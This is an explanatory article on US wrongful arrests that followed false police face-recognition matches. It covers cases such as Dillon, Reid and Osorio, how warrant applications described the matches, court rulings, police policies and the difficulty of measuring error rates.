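In April 2025 a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. Investigators ran the car park's surveillance footage through face-recognition software, which matched it to Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. His wife told Action News Jax that officers had called him an "85% match" (*Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job*). The buyer then picked Richardson from a photo line-up.

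A line-up built around a face match is weak support, however many people view it. The investigators showed this one to the buyer and, according to Reason, also to his brother. The buyer had met the seller in person, so he was at least a better witness than someone who had only glimpsed him.

Richardson learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home about something else. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and then another 50 in Jacksonville by his own account, or 53 according to Reason, for a total of 83 or 86. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after he had lost his job and his home.

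Time cards showed that he was at work in North Carolina, almost 400 miles away, when the seller met the buyer. It is unclear from the reporting when investigators first saw the cards, so either they disregarded his alibi or nobody had asked his employer. The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume face recognition had been "the deciding factor", but the line-up is the only other investigative step anyone has identified.

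### Robert Dillon and the evidence that stayed in the file

The same sheriff's office had run an earlier search for the police in Jacksonville Beach, a nearby town. The most detailed account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union filed in July for Robert Dillon. No court has decided whether its allegations are true.

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. In December a sergeant at the sheriff's office told the investigator, Scott O'Connell, by email that the software had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The figure is a similarity score, not a 93 per cent chance that the two images show the same person.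 The ACLU alleges that the sergeant did not mention how poor the image was or how many other candidates the search had returned.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had never been to Jacksonville Beach. He also described a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January an officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy that night and had not followed what the man said to the girl, but she recognised him as a regular customer. Two days later an analyst reported that no plate reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the date of the crime.

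The plate search is weak evidence that Dillon wasn't there, because he could have come in someone else's car or avoided the readers. The manager's remark about a regular customer is much stronger. A man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular at a local McDonald's, so her remark cast doubt on her choice. O'Connell could have checked it by looking for the same man in older footage or asking for the restaurant's mobile-order records, but the ACLU says he did neither.

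No one touched the file for the next six months. O'Connell applied for a warrant on 31 July 2024, and Judge London M. Kite signed it the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. When Dillon protested, the deputy told him the investigation was "all Jacksonville" and not his own department's. Dillon spent one night in jail and posted bond the next day. Prosecutors dropped the case on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest, although his lawyers count 69.

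The police dispute that the match was the only basis for the arrest. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police said two witnesses had picked Dillon, whereas the ACLU describes only the manager. Officials at each step could treat another step as the real check. Jacksonville Beach police said that the State Attorney's Office alone decided whether to proceed with a warrant. The sheriff, whose sergeant had supplied the match, said he would throw out any officer who offered him a match as probable cause. The Fargo chief pointed to the prosecutors who had reviewed the case against Lipps.

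### What the judge could see

A judge usually decides on a warrant without hearing from the suspect, so she depends on what the detective chooses to write. In Dillon's case, O'Connell disclosed the match but overstated it. Other detectives have not mentioned face recognition at all.

In Louisiana, a detective used the face-search company Clearview AI to identify Randal Reid as a handbag thief. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the detective wrote only that the name had come from "a credible source". One judge signed warrants on that basis against Reid and two other people, and a detective in another city used the identification to obtain another. Reid, who had never been to Louisiana, spent six days in jail. The sheriff's office later settled his lawsuit for $200,000.

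A Cleveland homicide detective seeking to search an apartment in *State v. Tolbert* wrote that police had "received an identification" from the "Fusion center", an office that shares intelligence between agencies. According to *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief supporting the defendant by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), the face recognition search had produced photographs of several people, and someone had warned the detective that the result was only an investigative lead.

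| Case | How the detective described the source | What the judge did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon | "93% match on facial features" | The image was poor; Dillon had denied it and lived 300 miles away; the plate search had found nothing |
| Reid | "a credible source" | The source was face-recognition software |
| Tolbert | An "identification" from the "Fusion center" | The source was face-recognition software, which had returned several people |

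Overstating a face match and omitting it mislead a judge in different ways. Suppose a judge takes "93% match" to mean a 93 per cent probability that the suspect is the thief, and treats the manager's choice as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, the figure used earlier for a fair line-up. She will be about 99 per cent sure that the police have the right man, whereas in the earlier invented example a match and a contaminated line-up gave a probability of about 10 per cent. If the detective writes only "a credible source", the judge cannot begin the calculation. The source might be an informant who knows the thief, or software that has never been tested on dark footage, and she cannot ask about error rates if she does not know that software was used.

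Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 US Supreme Court decision, a defendant can challenge a warrant after the fact if the officer misled the judge knowingly or recklessly. The court corrects the application and decides whether it would still show probable cause. Kessler argues in *State v. Tolbert* that the Cleveland application fails this test. The trial judge in that case suppressed the evidence from the search, but Bloomberg Law's *Scrutinize Facial Recognition Tech in Warrant, Ohio Court Orders* reports that an appeal court told him to reconsider because he had not properly stated his reasons. This remedy comes too late for someone who has already spent months in jail, and it helps only defendants who discover that the police used face recognition.

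Before signing a warrant, a judge can ask every applicant how the police first came across the suspect's name, even if she does not suspect that software was involved. In Reid's case, a truthful answer would have revealed the match. In Dillon's case, Judge Kite already knew about the match. O'Connell had also written that the manager chose "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge who knew how such line-ups go wrong could have asked whether anything else placed Dillon in Jacksonville Beach. The omissions therefore explain much, but not all, of the failure.

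### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled on an arrest that allegedly rested on a face match alone. The fullest account is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, from the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial. In August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and the bank's cameras recorded his face clearly. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran his image through face-recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile in another name. Images in the case show that the man's head shape, haircut and features differed from Osorio's, but Kilmer wrote in the criminal complaint that he had found the photograph with investigative tools and that the two men matched.

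Police arrested Osorio, a Nebraska resident, in Florida on 9 January 2025, and he remained in custody until 24 January. A grand jury, which hears only the prosecution's evidence, indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

Osorio sued Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. Kilmer asked for judgment on the pleadings, a decision in his favour based on the written claims before either side gathered evidence. The judge, who had to assume at that stage that Osorio's allegations were true, refused and let Osorio amend his complaint. The lawsuit can therefore continue, but the judge has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges.

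Meredith held that the Constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). A warrant would normally protect the officer, but not if he obtained it by knowingly or recklessly misleading the court about something that mattered. Kilmer's complaint described the crime, but only the investigative tools and the supposed match connected Osorio to it.

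Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had forbidden officers to rely on face recognition alone. Meredith replied that existing decisions barred officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence, and that the violation would have been obvious even without them. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by until it answers yes, then applies for a warrant based on "investigative tools". Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but he objected to trusting either without question. Kilmer may still obtain immunity if the evidence differs from the allegations.

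The ruling does not bind judges in other courts, and it concerns an arrest with no corroboration at all. In Dillon's and Richardson's cases, the police could point to a line-up. So could the Detroit police who arrested Porcha Woodruff, then eight months pregnant, for carjacking in February 2023. She spent ten hours in jail. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the lawsuit against the officer because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). A court may therefore accept as corroboration a line-up that only repeats the software's mistake.

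### Rules that call a match a lead

Police in Florence and Jacksonville Beach had written policies that face recognition could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Jacksonville Beach's general order described matches as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on the agency's own determination of identity, "not solely" on the software's results. The ACLU argues that an officer could read this as permission to run a line-up and treat the witness's choice as that determination. The order did not specify what counted as corroboration or require a supervisor to review the application.

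Similar gaps between policy and practice exist outside Florida and Kentucky. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on 23 police departments whose records were detailed enough to study. In 15 of them, officers had arrested people after a software match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own rules. The 23 were not a random sample, so the proportion may be different elsewhere, but the finding shows that the problem extends beyond a few careless detectives.

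Departments also have limited reasons to enforce the rules. Under a template policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges, which seems intended to keep violations out of civil lawsuits. Meredith nevertheless treated Florence's policy as a warning that Kilmer should have heeded. Fargo's written policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (Fargo Police Department, 2026), is dated 25 March 2026, the month Lipps's case became public.

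Detroit's 2024 settlement is more specific. It bars police from applying for a warrant based only on a face match and the resulting line-up. The settlement ended a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested in 2020. The city also paid him $300,000 and agreed to audit its earlier face-recognition arrests. Indiana now forbids arrests on those two grounds alone. Such a rule would have stopped the application for Dillon's arrest unless O'Connell found other evidence. A supervisor could check compliance from the file, and a judge would have a simple reason to refuse an application that broke the rule.

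The evidence that stricter rules reduce wrongful arrests is thin. The ACLU lists three such arrests in Detroit between July 2019 and February 2023, and none since. If the rate had stayed at three every four years, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none after February 2023 and before June 2026. More importantly, these cases can take years to emerge. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman wanted in Maryland, in June 2021, but the public did not learn of her case until April 2026. A drop in the number of searches could also explain the change. Detroit's record is encouraging, but a proper test would compare cities with and without stricter rules and count searches as well as arrests.

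Most American police forces face no such requirement. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes state laws as limited and uneven, with no consistent national framework. A New Jersey bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants had passed one committee by November 2026.

### Fifteen arrests, out of how many searches?

By June 2026 the ACLU knew of at least 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false face match. Yu and Wessler had earlier counted Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the falsely matched person from a line-up.

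The 15 known errors in the United States since 2019 cannot be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches or arrests to divide them by. They could be a tiny fraction of all searches, since British police alone run more than 25,000 face searches a month on their national database, according to Home Office figures in Eurasia Review. But 15 is also a minimum, because defendants who never learn that software produced their names cannot report the mistake, and police conceal the software's use in some warrant applications.

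Even when a system makes few errors, its error rate depends heavily on which total the errors are divided by. During a trial of live face recognition, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. The police reported an incorrect-alert rate of 0.0009 per cent, which is the share of all the faces scanned. About 4 per cent of the alerts were wrong. The first figure estimates a passer-by's chance of being flagged by mistake, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the second, which estimates the chance that the alert is wrong.

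Even with a 4 per cent error rate, 96 per cent of the alerts were right, or at least nobody found them to be wrong. The force does not treat an alert alone as grounds for arrest, and an officer must confirm it before intervening. The Australian figures do not show that any of the eight errors led to an arrest. Checking is also easier in this setting because the system looks for particular people whom the police already want, and the officer can stop the person and ask for identification. The Fargo detective, by contrast, had only photographs of a woman 1,200 miles away whom nobody had connected to the crime before the search.

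An identity document can prevent a wrongful arrest only if the officer believes it. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested a man named Killinger after a face match even though he had valid identification. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

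Matches have also helped police find the right people. Live face recognition helped London's Metropolitan Police locate people in cases that led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. In Cleveland, police say the disputed search found the murder weapon, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. If so, the match may have been right, although the detective misdescribed it to the judge. Face recognition had also reportedly matched Dillon correctly in an earlier, unrelated investigation.

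These successes do not show how often an arrest after a match is mistaken. To find out, a police force would have to record every arrest that began with a match and how each case ended. Action News Jax asked the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office and the local prosecutors whether other cases had been dismissed because of false matches, and what score investigators consider reliable. The sheriff's office said it was working on an answer, and the prosecutors had not replied when the story appeared.
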